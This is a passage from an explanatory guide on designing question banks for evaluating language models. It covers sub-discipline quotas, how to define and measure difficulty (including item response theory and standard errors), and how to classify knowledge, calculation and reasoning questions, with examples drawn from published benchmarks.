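| Sub-discipline | Bell acoustics | The organisers can see which parts of the field still lack questions. |
| Level, with a reason | Simple: one short calculation | A reviewer can argue with a reason more easily than with a bare label. |
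| Question type | Calculation | Readers can later see which kinds of question a model fails. |
| Originality statement | "I wrote this question myself, without AI, and have not published it." | The organisers have clear grounds for rejecting copied or generated questions. |
| Author and time spent | Contributor 07; 40 minutes | The organisers know whom to ask about errors and can budget for the next round. |

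Filling in the field for likely wrong answers can lead an author to change the question. If the first draft had used a ship moving at 5 m/s instead of a hovercraft, the correct answer would have been 9.855 seconds and the wrong method would have given 9.853, so a tolerance of 0.01 would have accepted both. At the hovercraft's speed of 34 m/s, the two answers are far enough apart for the grader to tell which method the model used.

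## How is a field's range of sub-disciplines covered?

Experts write about what they know, so organisers who want a bank to cover a whole field need a plan before the writing starts. Examiners call this plan a blueprint, a table that sets how many questions each sub-discipline, difficulty level and question type should have. A blueprint for 60 questions on the invented field of fog-bell engineering might look like this, with the difficulty levels left out.

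| Sub-discipline | Knowledge | Calculation | Reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell acoustics | 6 | 12 | 6 | 24 |
| Striking mechanisms | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Mounting and corrosion | 8 | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

An organiser who already has 24 questions on acoustics can turn down the next one and ask for something on corrosion instead.

The totals in the last column are the hardest part to agree on, and examiners of human students have several ways to set them. *The pearls and pitfalls of setting high-quality multiple choice questions*, a guide to clinical exams, multiplies how often a condition occurs by how much it matters for health, then allots questions in proportion to that score. A condition that scores 6 out of a combined 60 for all conditions gets 2 of 20 questions. *Bridging the theory-practice gap in laboratory medicine* describes a 100-point exam that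 allots points by teaching time instead, so a subject with 20% of the teaching hours gets 20 points.

Equal shares are simpler but can work badly. A group of Brazilian medical schools first divided a 120-question exam equally among six areas. According to *Absence of item origin bias on a Brazilian interinstitutional Progress Test examination*, this led to an imbalance between areas and low reliability, so the schools switched to unequal shares, with 28.3% for internal medicine. The clinical method is probably the best starting point for a bank that tests language models. Frequency would then mean how often people will ask the model about a topic, and importance would mean how serious a wrong answer would be.

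### Where the list of sub-disciplines comes from

Some professions already have a list of their sub-disciplines that a question bank can follow. *Evaluating large language models on a highly-specialized topic, radiation oncology physics* (Holmes, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a 100-question exam on the physics of treating cancer with radiation, written by an experienced medical physicist. Its seven categories, and the number of questions in each, follow the official study guide of the American Board of Radiology. The categories range from 10 questions on radiation measurements to 20 on treatment planning.

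When a question bank follows a professional syllabus, the weight given to each sub-discipline doesn't depend on its builder's tastes. Comparison with people is also more meaningful. Holmes and colleagues gave the exam to nine medical physicists, and GPT-4 beat their average score, although the physicists did better on the 17 questions that needed a calculation. However, a syllabus mostly covers what newcomers to a profession must know, and many fields don't have one.

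A university curriculum is an easily found list of subjects for a question bank to cover. Before collecting questions for R-Bench, Guo and colleagues surveyed what 19 Tsinghua departments teach and listed more than 100 courses. Student collectors then looked for questions that matched the list. The researchers later limited each subject to 50 questions, which keeps a popular subject from dominating the bank but doesn't guarantee a minimum number for the others. The 1,094 questions without images cover 108 subjects, an average of about ten each.

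Organisers can also list the areas people work in. *PetroBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides petroleum engineering into drilling, production (getting the oil out of the well) and reservoir engineering (predicting how oil moves through the rock). Each has 100 multiple-choice and 100 true/false questions, and the full bank of 1,200 items also includes open questions. Despite these equal quotas, the bank has gaps elsewhere, as only 19 of the 300 short-answer questions test calculation.

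A question bank can cover a field by both academic discipline and type of work. *BizCompass* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes four disciplines, including finance and statistics, from business-school curricula and three kinds of work from O*NET, a classification of occupations. A reader can then see whether a model knows statistics and whether it can do a consultant's tasks.

### What happens without quotas

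Listing a field's sub-disciplines does little to balance a question bank unless each one has a target number of questions. *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (Ermilov, 2026) names seven domains but sets no quotas for them. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, 5 to 12 per chapter, from two textbooks and some open course material. One of the textbooks is about well logging, the measurement of rock properties with instruments lowered into a well. As a result, 272 of the 505 questions are labelled petrophysics, the study of those properties, while only 14 are labelled production engineering. Ermilov did set difficulty targets of 30% easy, 50% medium and 20% hard, and the finished bank came close, at 26%, 54% and 20%. Similar targets for the domains would probably have helped too, though the model would have needed more source material on production.

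When experts write the questions, the areas covered depend on the authors' specialties rather than on the contents of books. Stump and colleagues list the research areas of the 100 Leipzig questions, using labels that a language model assigned and the authors checked. A question can have several labels. Algebraic geometry appears on 36 questions, algebraic combinatorics on 22 and matroid theory, another branch of combinatorics, on 18. Number theory and analysis appear on three each, and probability theory on one. The project began at a combinatorics meeting, and its published guidelines set no number of questions per area.

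An imbalance between sub-disciplines matters little if the aim is to find out whether models can solve some research-level problems. But a high score mostly reflects ability in algebra, geometry and combinatorics, and a model that knew no probability theory might lose only one point. Such an imbalance is easiest to correct when organisers are inviting contributors. A few more probabilists among the 49 contributors could have filled the gap in probability.

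### QuantumBench's fields and types

Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues (2025) describe the coverage of their question bank, *QuantumBench*, unusually clearly. They took questions from 15 online courses and textbooks on quantum science, turned them into eight-option multiple-choice items and labelled each by field and type. Algebraic items require a formula, numerical items require a calculation with numbers, and conceptual items require neither.

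| Field | Algebraic | Numerical | Conceptual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum mechanics | 177 | 21 | 14 | 212 |
| Optics | 101 | 41 | 15 | 157 |
| Quantum field theory | 104 | 1 | 2 | 107 |
| Quantum chemistry | 16 | 64 | 6 | 86 |
| Quantum computation | 54 | 1 | 5 | 60 |
| Photonics | 54 | 1 | 2 | 57 |
| Mathematics | 37 | 0 | 0 | 37 |
| String theory | 31 | 0 | 2 | 33 |
| Nuclear physics | 1 | 15 | 2 | 18 |
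| Total as published | 575 | 144 | 50 | 769 |

(The rows add up to 767 items and 48 conceptual ones, so two conceptual items are missing from the published breakdown.)

Three quarters of the items are algebraic, and 13 of the 27 combinations of field and type have fewer than ten items. Some field scores are therefore narrower than their names suggest. The nuclear physics score mainly measures numerical calculation, and the quantum field theory score measures almost only algebra.

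Each item's field describes its own topic, which may differ from the subject of the course it came from. A course on applied nuclear physics supplied 38 items, but the bank has only 18 under nuclear physics. Checking each item makes the labels more accurate, but it also means that organisers can't rely on a course title to fill a quota.

### How precise is a score in one field?

A score on a small group of items depends partly on which questions the authors happened to write. The standard error estimates how much the score would typically vary if they had written a different set of the same kind. For a model that answers a share $p$ of $n$ items correctly, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the usual formula:

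$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error for a score of 80% is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/212}$, or about 2.7 percentage points, on QuantumBench's 212 quantum mechanics items, and about 9.4 points on its 18 nuclear physics items. Halving the error takes four times as many items. If the same 769 items were spread evenly over the nine fields, each field would have about 85 items and a standard error of about 4.3 points at the same score.

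People often turn a standard error into a 95% interval by adding and subtracting about twice the standard error. Bowyer and colleagues show that this works badly for small groups of questions. A model that answers all 18 questions correctly would have a standard error of zero, as if its score were certain. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which allows for the small number of questions. For 18 correct answers out of 18, it runs from 82% to 100%, and for 14 out of 18, from 55% to 91%. No formula can make one or two questions enough to measure a field, and Bowyer and colleagues note that some of FrontierMath's 23 categories have fewer than three.

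The true uncertainty may be larger still, because the formula treats the items as independent. Questions from the same course may share a style or depend on the same idea, so a model that fails one is more likely to fail the others. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, gives a standard correction, which multiplies the error by

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of items per source and $\rho$ measures how similar a model's results are within a source. In a set of programming tasks, Qiu found a typical $\rho$ of 0.037 for tasks from the same software project. If QuantumBench's 18 nuclear items all came from one course and were equally similar, their standard error would rise from 9.4 to about 12 points.

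Small groups of questions can also make a model's abilities look more uneven than they are. GPT-4o's accuracy on R-Bench ranged from 30.4% in its weakest department to 68.3% in its strongest, a gap of 38 points. The text questions cover 18 departments, with about 61 questions each. If GPT-4o were equally good at all of them, chance alone would still produce a gap of roughly 23 points. The differences are probably real, but smaller than they appear. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the number of questions and the standard error next to every score, which would help readers see how much of a gap could be due to chance.

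### Averaging over items or over fields

The overall score depends on how much weight each field gets. With $s_f$ as the score in field $f$ and $w_f$ as its weight, the overall score is

$$S = \sum_f w_f s_f$$

Averaging over items weights each field by its share of the items, while averaging over fields weights every field equally. The two methods can rank models differently, as in these invented scores for two of QuantumBench's fields.

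| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum mechanics (212 items) | 170 right (80.2%) | 159 right (75.0%) |
| Nuclear physics (18 items) | 9 right (50.0%) | 15 right (83.3%) |
| Average over items | 77.8% | 75.7% |
| Average over fields | 65.1% | 79.2% |

Model A has the higher average over items because 92% of them are on quantum mechanics, while Model B has the higher average over fields because of six nuclear physics questions. The average over fields is also less precise, with a standard error of about 6 points for Model A, compared with 2.7 for the same model's average over items.

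If a blueprint sets the number of items in each field according to the field's importance, as in the radiation oncology exam, an average over all items already has the right weights. If the numbers depend on which courses or authors were available, that average gives the most weight to the fields whose questions were easiest to collect. Averaging the field scores avoids this, but gives nuclear physics the same weight as quantum mechanics. It is therefore best to publish the score for each field, so that a nuclear engineer and a chemist can each apply their own weights.

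### Comparing one model's scores in different fields

Minami and colleagues advise against comparing a model's scores in different fields, because difficulty and the amount of expertise required vary between their fields and question types. If a model scores 85% in quantum chemistry and 70% in optics, for example, the optics questions may be harder. They had no human scores to show how hard each field's questions are for people. They recommend comparing different models within a category, since every model then faces the same questions.

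PetroBench shows that comparing scores between sub-disciplines can be misleading. The eight models did worst in drilling on multiple-choice questions, averaging about 38%, but best in drilling on true/false questions, averaging 71%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice scores were low because training data contain too little of the detailed knowledge that drilling requires. But a general lack of drilling knowledge would not easily explain both results. The multiple-choice questions on drilling may have been harder than the others, or more of them may have had faulty answer keys.

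In FormationEval, petrophysics had the lowest average score across 72 models, at 87.5%. But only 18% of the petrophysics questions were easy, compared with 26% in the whole bank, so the low score may partly reflect the difficulty of the questions.

Comparing two models' scores in each field can show their relative strengths. If one model leads another by ten points in optics and trails it by ten in quantum chemistry, it is relatively stronger in optics, provided both fields have enough questions that gaps of that size are unlikely to be due to chance.

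## What makes a question simple, medium or hard?

A difficulty level can record how hard a specialist expects a question to be, or how well people or models answered it. Banks use the words simple, medium and hard for both, and define them so differently that a hard question in one bank can count as simple in another. Organisers can use expected levels in a blueprint because these are available while people are still writing the bank. Measured levels are available only after the questions have been tried, and they may change when new models come out.

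### Levels set by judgement

Acharya and colleagues had specialists set the difficulty levels in NuclearQA. The specialists judged how hard each question was by the standards of the nuclear field, without considering how a model might perform on it. They rated 31 questions easy, 33 medium and 36 hard. An overall judgement like this can account for everything that makes a question hard, from obscure facts to awkward algebra. But the paper gives no criteria for the levels, so a second group of specialists would have little guidance for adding questions at the same levels.

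Ermilov defined the difficulty levels in FormationEval, the petroleum geoscience bank, by stage of education. Easy questions are for undergraduates and test definitions and recall. Medium questions are for graduates or professionals, who have to apply a concept to a situation. Hard questions are for specialists and involve several concepts at once or unusual cases. Most people in the field will easily understand these levels, but each combines a stage of education with a kind of task, and the two don't always go together. A specialist may have to recall an obscure definition, and first-year students may have to combine several ideas in an exam.

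Minami and colleagues treated background knowledge and difficulty separately in QuantumBench. Three researchers in quantum science rated difficulty on a five-level scale, based on how easily a solver finds the method and how much work the method then takes.

| Level | Finding the method | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The answer is immediate | No work needed |
| 2 | Obvious | Simple calculations |
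| 3 | Comes to mind quickly | Somewhat tedious |
| 4 | Takes some thought, or is obvious | Very tedious if the method is obvious |
| 5 | Hard to identify | Not specified |

Level 4 includes both questions that require finding an idea and questions that mainly require tedious steps. Algebra software helps much more with the second kind, so those questions may be easy for a model that can use it.

The same researchers rated how much expertise a reader needs to understand each question. A non-specialist can follow a level 1 question, and anybody who has studied physics can follow one at level 2. Level 3 requires having read technical texts in the field, and level 4 requires doing research in it. A short exercise in string theory can therefore rate low for difficulty and high for expertise.

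Grading questions by length takes much less work. *QCBench* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 350 chemistry calculations from textbooks and existing banks. Its difficulty grades are based on the assumption that longer questions are harder, with the boundaries between easy, medium and difficult set at 200 and 400 tokens (the word fragments that models read). This gave 70 easy, 128 medium and 152 difficult questions. Anyone can reproduce the labels exactly, but a question is often longer because its author has spelled out the assumptions, so clarifying a vague question could move it from easy to medium.

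FrontierMath sorts its problems into tiers by how close they are to research. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers run from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones that would suit an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. The corrected version of June 2026 has 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* adds that a typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest ones take days. Working time is a useful measure of difficulty because it means roughly the same thing in chemistry as in mathematics, but it is only an estimate unless someone times real solvers.

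### One question under several schemes

A question from QuantumBench shows how much these definitions can differ. In quantum mechanics, a set of quantities that one can measure together is complete if their values determine the state of the system. The question asks whether $L_x^2+L_y^2$ and $L_z$ form a complete set, where $L_x$, $L_y$ and $L_z$ are the components of angular momentum along three axes. The answer in the key is yes. Adding $L_z^2$ to the first quantity gives the square of the total angular momentum, and physics students learn that this and $L_z$ together determine the state of a rotating system.

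The researchers rated the question level 2, or easy, but the models that Minami and colleagues tested got it right only 29.2% of the time on average.

| Scheme | What counts | Level |
|---|---|---|
| QuantumBench difficulty | Obvious method, simple calculation | 2 of 5 |
| QuantumBench expertise | Anyone who has studied physics can follow it | Probably 2 of 4 |
| FormationEval | Undergraduate topic, but the solver has to apply a concept | Easy or medium |
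| QCBench length | Well under 200 tokens | Easy |
| FrontierMath | Undergraduate problem that takes minutes | Tier 1 at most |
| Share of models that succeed | 29.2% | Probably hard |

(Minami and colleagues published the difficulty level and the 29.2%. The other entries come from applying each definition to the question.)

Minami and colleagues attribute the low score to models skipping steps. One model noticed that two different states share the same value of $L_x^2+L_y^2$ and concluded that the set was incomplete, although the states have different values of $L_z$. The wording may also have contributed, because the printed question doesn't specify the kind of system. A physicist who assumed a particle that can move freely in space could reasonably answer no, since the two quantities don't determine its distance from the centre.

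The schemes can also give conflicting ratings in the opposite case, when a question looks easy on paper but is hard to solve. The next table reuses the invented example of a fog bell that rings every 10 seconds and a hovercraft that travels at 34 m/s.

| Level by steps | Question | What the solver has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The hovercraft heads straight for the bell through still air. How many seconds apart does the pilot hear the rings? | Use one standard formula (answer: 9.09) |
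| Medium | The same, but a wind of 10 m/s blows from the bell towards the hovercraft, which keeps its speed over the water. | Correct the speed of sound for the wind first (answer: 9.11) |
| Hard | The hovercraft follows a straight line that misses the bell. The pilot notes the exact times of three rings. How close to the bell will the hovercraft pass? | Set up an equation for each ring and find a way to combine them |

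All three questions would be easy if graded by length, and probably also if graded by educational stage, because they need only school physics and algebra. For a bank of calculations, the number of steps and the effort of finding the method are the best basis for difficulty levels, because a second specialist can check both against the worked solution. Questions that only test knowledge have no steps to count, so the writers need another rule, such as how widely textbooks cover the fact.

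### Do specialists agree on the level?

Two specialists can read the same definition and still choose different levels. Minami and colleagues tried to prevent this by holding a meeting and giving their three raters a written guideline. Raters could skip questions outside their expertise, and the final level was the median of the three ratings. The paper doesn't report how often the raters agreed.

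The median hides disagreement between raters. A question rated 2, 2 and 2 gets the same level as one rated 1, 2 and 5. Extreme levels also become rare, since a question with three ratings reaches level 5 only if at least two raters choose it. No question in QuantumBench has the top level for difficulty or expertise. That fits a bank made from course material, but individual raters may still have found some questions very hard.

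A percentage of agreement would help, but it has to be compared with chance. Two people who pick one of three levels at random will agree on about a third of the questions. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by setting chance agreement to 0 and perfect agreement to 1. If two raters agree on 60% of the questions and chance alone would give 33%, kappa is

$$\frac{0.60-0.33}{1-0.33} \approx 0.40$$

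When the levels are ordered, weighted kappa penalizes confusing simple with hard more than confusing simple with medium. Publishing the individual ratings along with the final level would take little extra work and would let readers see which questions the raters disagreed on.

Language models don't reliably rate difficulty as people do, which limits their use as substitutes for extra raters. When Minami and colleagues gave GPT-5 their definitions of the levels, it rated the questions as harder than they had. They put most questions at level 2 or 3, while GPT-5 spread them about evenly over levels 2 to 4. They suspect that GPT-5 could not tell the middle levels apart, and that long descriptions and many equations made elementary questions look advanced.

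### Measuring difficulty from results

The simplest measure of difficulty is the share of solvers who get a question right. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) used it on six sets of multiple-choice questions about computer security, four of them based on professional certification exams. It ranked the questions in each set by average accuracy across models and split them into three equal groups. This method always labels a third of the questions hard, even if nothing in the set is hard. In two of the sets, even small models got nearly all of the easy and medium questions right.

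The share of people who solve a question also depends on who tries it. Suppose 60% of a strong class solves question A and 50% of a weak class solves question B. Question A has the higher share, but it may well be harder.

Item response theory, a group of statistical methods from educational testing, separates the difficulty of a question from the ability of the people who answer it. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

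$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-a(\theta-b))}$$

Here $\theta$ is the solver's ability and $b$ is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope $a$ controls how quickly the probability of a correct answer rises with ability. A solver whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The notation $\exp(x)$ means $e^x$, where $e$ is about 2.718.

For a question with difficulty $b=0$ and slope $a=1.5$, a solver with an ability of 1 answers correctly with probability $1/(1+\exp(-1.5))$, or about 82%. For a solver with an ability of −1, the probability is about 18%. If the slope were only 0.3, the probabilities would be 57% and 43%, and the question would hardly separate the two solvers.

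Nobody can observe these values directly, so a program estimates them by finding the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit a table of who answered which questions correctly. In the example of the two classes, suppose that every strong student has an ability of 1, every weak student has an ability of −1, and both slopes are 1. Then question A has a difficulty of about 0.6 and question B has a difficulty of −1, so A is harder. To put both classes on one scale, the program needs something that connects them, such as a few questions that both classes have tried.

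An early application to language models, *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024), calculated a difficulty for every problem in six collections. For mathematics competitions, it started from the percentage of students who had solved each problem. For three existing banks (school arithmetic, science and common sense), it used thousands of models' results on a public leaderboard. For programming contests and chess puzzles, it used Glicko-2, a rating system for players, and treated each attempt as a game between a person and a problem.

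Ding and colleagues set the slope to 1 for all questions and, where guessing was possible, added a guessing term $c$:

$$P = c + \frac{1-c}{1+\exp(-(\theta-b))}$$

With four options, $c$ is about 0.25, so a solver whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly instead of 50%. They found that this simple version worked best on their data. However, because its slope is fixed, it cannot identify questions that weak solvers get right as often as strong ones, which are worth checking for mistakes.

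On their final scale from 0 to 1, a problem about how many cupcakes two people can frost in five minutes has a difficulty of 0.13. The difficulty is 0.78 for a problem about how many different integers a 16 × 16 table can contain if no row or column has more than four. Both problems are about 30 words long, which is further evidence against using length as a measure of difficulty.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether difficulty for models matches difficulty for people. They asked 50 participants which of two problems was harder and took the majority of five votes for each pair. The rankings calculated from results matched people's choices best for school arithmetic. For the science and common-sense questions, many participants said they could not easily tell which was harder, so a mismatch there doesn't necessarily mean that models and people struggle with different things. Rankings by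 GPT-4 Turbo matched people's choices less well than the calculated rankings did.

Most question banks will have trouble copying this method because it needs many solvers. A new bank might have results from only ten or twenty models, some of them closely related, so its estimates would be rough. In that case, the share of correct answers is probably a good enough measure of difficulty, as long as the makers say which models they used. Keppler and colleagues call their method an adaptation of item response theory, but they too only average the results and don't estimate any model's ability.

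### Do the labels predict what models get wrong?

QuantumBench provides the most direct test of specialists' labels, since researchers set the levels and 27 models then answered the questions. Accuracy fell as the difficulty level rose, so the labels reflect how hard the questions are for models. But accuracy didn't differ significantly between levels 2 and 3, where most of the questions are, or between the two lowest levels of expertise. Acharya and colleagues don't report accuracy by level for NuclearQA, so its labels can't be tested in the same way.

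In FormationEval, GPT-5.2 assigned the difficulty levels when it wrote the questions. Models did best on the easy questions and worst on the medium ones. The ten weakest models scored 63–87% on easy questions, 55–78% on medium and 59–82% on hard. One question labelled easy was among the ten that most models failed.

Ermilov offers several explanations. Medium questions more often need a calculation (8.8% against 5.1% of hard questions), ask for a comparison or concern a particular measuring tool. The correct option is also easier to guess in the hard questions, because it is the longest in 55.6% of them, compared with 40.5% of the medium questions. Chance may also have contributed. For a model that scores about 70%, the standard error of the difference between medium and hard is about 5 points, which is more than the gap in the ranges above.

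Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern with labels based on length. OpenAI's o3 answered 58.6% of the easy questions correctly, 43.2% of the medium ones and 48.7% of the difficult ones. The researchers then had another model, Qwen3-Max, reassign the levels based on the questions' content. The number of difficult questions fell from 152 to 50, and o3's scores became 57.4%, 42.7% and 38.0%.

The new order looks more sensible, and Xie and colleagues conclude that the old one was probably an artefact of measuring length. But the evidence for a difference between medium and difficult is weak under both sets of labels. o3's scores on the two levels differ by only about 5 points under either set, with a standard error of about 6 points for the labels based on length and about 8 points for the new ones. The gap between easy and medium is about 15 points under both sets and is harder to attribute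 to chance.

In all three banks, the labels separate the easiest questions from the rest better than they separate the middle level from the one above it. This is partly due to sample size, since 100 questions per level can show a difference of 15 or 20 points between two levels, but often not a difference of 5.

Keppler and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting with the questions that models had failed and asking GPT-5 to describe what these had in common. According to its descriptions, easy questions ask for basic facts such as an acronym or a default port number, and medium questions require a model to apply a principle to a situation. Hard questions depend on specialised details such as the exact commands for one company's products or the content of a formal industrial standard.

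These descriptions are plausible but predict the level of a new question poorly. Keppler and colleagues asked GPT-5 to use them to sort questions into the three groups, leaving out the questions it had used to write them. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false assignments, was 39.0%, compared with 33.3% for random guessing and 36.7% when it used descriptions it had written without knowing which questions were hard. On the four certification sets alone, the average was about 45%, but some of these sets are so small that their tests probably used only about ten questions.

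The hard group suggests one way models and people differ. An engineer can look up a command in the manual in a minute, so a specialist might well label a question about it simple. A model without web access has to have learned the command in training, and Keppler and colleagues suspect that training data contain few such details. On the set about one company's security products, the best of their models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored only 62.4%.

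Calculations have also sometimes been harder for models than for people, as they were for GPT-4 in the 2023 radiation oncology exam. Models have since become much better at calculation. A label that describes the task itself, such as "three steps, standard method", will stay correct even as models improve.

### Simple questions that strong models miss

Real models perform less evenly than they would if a single ability decided every answer. In that case, a strong model would almost never fail a simple question. Under the formula with a slope of 1, a solver whose ability is 5 points above a question's difficulty answers correctly 99.3% of the time.

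*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 elementary prompts that most people can solve without special knowledge. For one prompt, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions. In single attempts, the top five of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure, which counts a family as solved only if the model succeeds consistently across its versions and repeated attempts.

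Some drop is unavoidable when a model has to succeed several times. If it has a 97% chance on each prompt and its errors are independent, it will get four in a row right about 89% of the time, so the stricter figure doesn't show that the related versions were unusually hard. Small error rates still add up quickly. At 97% accuracy, a model will get about 30 of 1,000 routine questions wrong, and users may not notice because they don't expect mistakes on easy questions.

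The results are weaker evidence about ordinary simple questions than the test's name suggests. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts, so the test leaves out the easy questions that all five models got right every time. And 73% of the wrong answers were in visual perception, which hardly matters for a bank of text questions in chemistry or physics. A bank's simple questions are still worth asking several times and in slightly different versions, especially if people will rely on the model for routine work.

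### Attempts, tools and dates

Measured difficulty also depends on how many attempts a model gets. In September 2026, Stump and colleagues gave the 100 Leipzig questions to seven recent models, two of them in two versions, with one attempt per question. Four questions went unsolved, but weaker models had solved two of those four in May, when they had 20 attempts each.

Luck can easily produce such a result. A model with a 10% chance of solving a question has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts. If nine models each have the same 10% chance and make one independent attempt, there is a 39% chance that they all fail. The question is equally hard in both cases, but it is more likely to be labelled "unsolved" after the second test.

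Many of the Leipzig questions were in this uncertain range. In May, GPT-5.5 got 27 questions right in all 20 attempts and never got 25 right. It got the other 48 right only some of the time, so a single attempt could have made any of them look easy or hard. The share of correct attempts is a much better measure for these questions than a single pass or fail, and makers who can do the extra runs should report it.

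A question's difficulty also depends on which tools the model can use. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 of the questions when it could run code, but only 68 when it could search the web and not run code. The settings also differed slightly, as the run with code allowed the model more effort. Without code, the model often used up its budget on repeated searches and never gave an answer, so some questions were hard only because of how the test was set up.

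The best result from a single attempt at each question rose from 44 in May to 91 in September, although the September models also had web search and most could run code. A difficulty level based on model results can therefore be out of date within months, and it should be recorded with the models, date, number of attempts and tools used. The level a specialist assigned should be kept alongside it, so that readers can still tell how hard the question is for a person once most models can answer it.

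## How are knowledge, calculation and reasoning questions told apart?

A question's type describes the kind of work needed to answer it. For a knowledge question, the solver must recall a fact, definition or rule. For a calculation question, the solver must choose a formula or procedure and carry it out to get a result. For a reasoning question, the solver must work out which facts or principles apply and combine them into a conclusion that none of them gives alone. Questions of any type can be simple or hard.

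### One apparatus, three questions

The sample questions that Minami and colleagues print from QuantumBench include one about Lloyd's mirror, a classic optics experiment. Light from a narrow slit reaches a screen both directly and by reflection from a flat glass mirror. The two waves reinforce or cancel each other where they meet, which produces a row of bright and dark stripes, called fringes, on the screen. The solver has to find the spacing of the fringes when the slit is 1 mm above the mirror and 1 m from the screen, and the wavelength is 500 nm.

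The reflected light appears to come from a mirror image of the slit, 1 mm below the surface. The two sources are therefore 2 mm apart, or twice the height $h$. For a wavelength $\lambda$ and a distance $L$ to the screen, the spacing is

$$\frac{\lambda L}{2h} = \frac{500\ \text{nm} \times 1\ \text{m}}{2\ \text{mm}} = 0.25\ \text{mm}$$

A solver who forgets to double the height gets 0.50 mm, which is one of the seven distractors.

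The table adds a knowledge question and a reasoning question about the same apparatus. Both are invented for this comparison.

| Type | Question | Answer | What the solver has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | By what fraction of a cycle does reflection off glass at a grazing angle shift a light wave? | One half | Remember the fact |
| Calculation | How far apart are the fringes? | 0.25 mm | Find the formula and insert three values |
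| Reasoning | The far end of the mirror touches the screen. Is the screen bright or dark at the point of contact? | Dark | Notice that both routes are equally long there, which would make the waves reinforce, and that the reflection has shifted one of them by half a cycle, so they cancel |

(A real bank would need a less guessable version of the last question.)

The calculation also requires knowledge, because the solver has to know that a mirror image acts as a second source. A wrong answer can therefore come from the wrong formula or from bad arithmetic. In October 2025, five chatbots got between 45% and 63% of Herambourg and colleagues' everyday calculation questions right. The researchers sorted the mistakes and found that 35% involved rounding and 33% faulty arithmetic, with wrong formulas in a separate category. Sorting mistakes this way requires judgement. For the deposit question,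 whose correct answer is $53,892.27, the researchers classed an answer of $53,890.45 as a rounding or precision issue. It is $1.82 off, so any rounding must have happened partway through the calculation.

The answer format also affects what a calculation question tests. Four of the eight options for the Lloyd's mirror question are 25 mm or more, and anyone with a rough idea of the size of such fringes can rule them out without a formula. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reports a test in which models first chose from options, then had to write a program that computed the answer to the same questions. Their accuracy was 12 to 39 percentage points lower when they wrote programs, even after a correction for guessing and with a tolerance of 20%. Part of that range depends on whether the comparison includes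 questions with faulty answer keys.

### What the published schemes classify

Acharya and colleagues classify the questions in NuclearQA by the form of the answer: 17 numerical, 26 scientific (such as the name of a particle), 20 that combine the two, and 37 general. These labels help in choosing a grading method, but they are a poor guide to the work a question requires. For example, the atomic number of oxygen and the number of neutrons in a U-238 atom are both numerical answers, but only the second requires a subtraction, while the first can be answered from memory.

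QuantumBench sorts its questions by task into algebraic, numerical and conceptual types. The conceptual type includes every question without an explicit calculation, so it combines knowledge and reasoning. In one published example, the solver has to decide which of three expressions in quantum field theory are Lorentz invariant, meaning they stay the same for observers moving at different constant speeds. A physicist might either remember the answer or work it out.

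For PetroBench, Wang and colleagues distinguish four capabilities that petroleum engineers need: understanding concepts, analysing problems, assessing possible solutions, and computing quantities. They match these loosely to answer formats, using term definitions to test understanding and short answers to test analysis and assessment. But they report their main 2026 results by format. Kimi-K2.5 scored highest on multiple-choice questions (65.3%) and Gemini 3 Pro on true/false questions (74.3%), but these scores don't show how well a model calculates.

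Other schemes classify questions by the mental process they require. Ríos-García and colleagues use only two types, knowledge and reasoning, and put quantitative problems under reasoning. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) sorts 24 whole benchmarks the same way, according to what most of their questions require.

The revised version of Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of educational goals, has six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. Calculations mostly belong under "apply", which covers carrying out a known procedure. The levels on either side, "understand" and "analyse", are harder to tell apart. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) lists inferring and comparing under "understand", while *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) lists them under "analyse".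 The second paper also allows recall questions only at the easy level, which rules out questions about the obscure facts that models often miss.

When a question involves several levels, *RouterArena* (2025) instructs the model that assigns the labels to choose the highest level required.

A taxonomy can also simply restate the answer format. *Benchmarking for Domain-Specific LLMs* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) classes every yes-or-no question as memorisation and every open-ended one as creation. Some of the open-ended questions come from a university's list of frequently asked questions, and the score depends on how many words and phrases an answer shares with the reference answer. A model could do well on these creation questions by repeating the university's text.

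The next table applies five of these schemes to the three Lloyd's mirror questions.

| Scheme | What it classifies | Half-cycle shift | Fringe spacing | Bright or dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuclearQA | Answer | Numerical | Numerical | General |
| QuantumBench | Task | Conceptual | Numerical | Conceptual |
| PetroBench | Task | Understanding concepts | Computing quantities | Analysing problems |
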